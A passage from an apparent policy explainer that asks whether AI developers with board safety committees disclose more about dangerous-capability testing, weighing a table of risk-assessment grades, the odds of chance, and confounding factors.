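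Google and xAI, which had no safety committee, published their cards for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 late. The lack of a committee may not explain the delays, since OpenAI had one when it released GPT-4.1 without a card.

### Do developers with safety committees disclose more?

The Future of Life Institute's 2026 grades for risk assessment allow a rough comparison.

| Developer | Safety committee of the board? | Areas of dangerous capability with published tests | Grade for risk assessment |
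|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes, since May 2024 | Four of five | C+ |
| Anthropic | None designated in December 2025; one named by October 2026 | All five | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | No clear board role in its framework | All five | C+ |
| Meta | No clear board role in its framework | Four of five | D+ |
| xAI | No clear board role in its framework | Four of five | D− |

OpenAI and Anthropic, the two companies that now have committees, both received the highest grade in the group. Google received the same grade without a committee, and it published tests in one more area than OpenAI. Anthropic may not have had its committee when the panel collected its evidence. If it didn't, OpenAI was the only company with a committee, and two of the four without one received the same grade.

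Chance could easily produce this pattern. If committees had no effect and any two of the five companies were equally likely to have them, both companies with committees would get the top grade, a C+, 30% of the time, because three of the ten possible pairs consist entirely of companies with that grade.

Even a perfect result, with only OpenAI and Anthropic receiving a C+, would not have settled the question. The probability of that happening by chance would have been one in ten, and researchers usually want it to be below one in twenty before they call a result statistically significant.

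Adding the other four developers that the panel graded would help a little. Nine companies form 36 possible pairs, so a perfect result would occur by chance about 3% of the time. But Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai are based in China or France and work under different laws, and a researcher would first have to find out what their boards do. The panel did not grade Naver, which Stelling and colleagues scored as highly as OpenAI for board oversight.

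Even if a result ruled out chance, factors other than board committees could explain why some of these companies disclose more than others. Anthropic's founders wanted to build a more careful company, and founders with that aim are likely to hire more safety researchers, publish more and give their board a larger role. OpenAI began as a nonprofit with a public mission and later had to satisfy two attorneys general. Google can fund extensive testing with money from its other businesses.

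Disclosure could also lead to board oversight, since a developer that already reports its tests openly loses little by creating a committee to check them.

Comparing a company with its own past removes some of these differences, but not enough to isolate the effect of board oversight. OpenAI's risk assessment grade fell between the two editions of the index although its committee kept its powers, and Anthropic's fell by the same amount. A change in how the panel graded is at least as likely to explain the lower grades as a change in either company's behaviour.

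If system cards improve after the White House accord, it will be hard to tell whether board committees were responsible. If Google, Meta and xAI all create committees, researchers could compare their cards before and after, as with the 2003 stock exchange rules. But the accord's internal teams and outside auditors, and New York's new disclosure law, are due at about the same time and could also explain any improvement.

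Records from a single company could be more useful than another ranking. For example, OpenAI could name the two releases its committee delayed and let a researcher compare the system cards drafted before each delay with the published versions. Outsiders could then see whether the directors had changed what the public was told.
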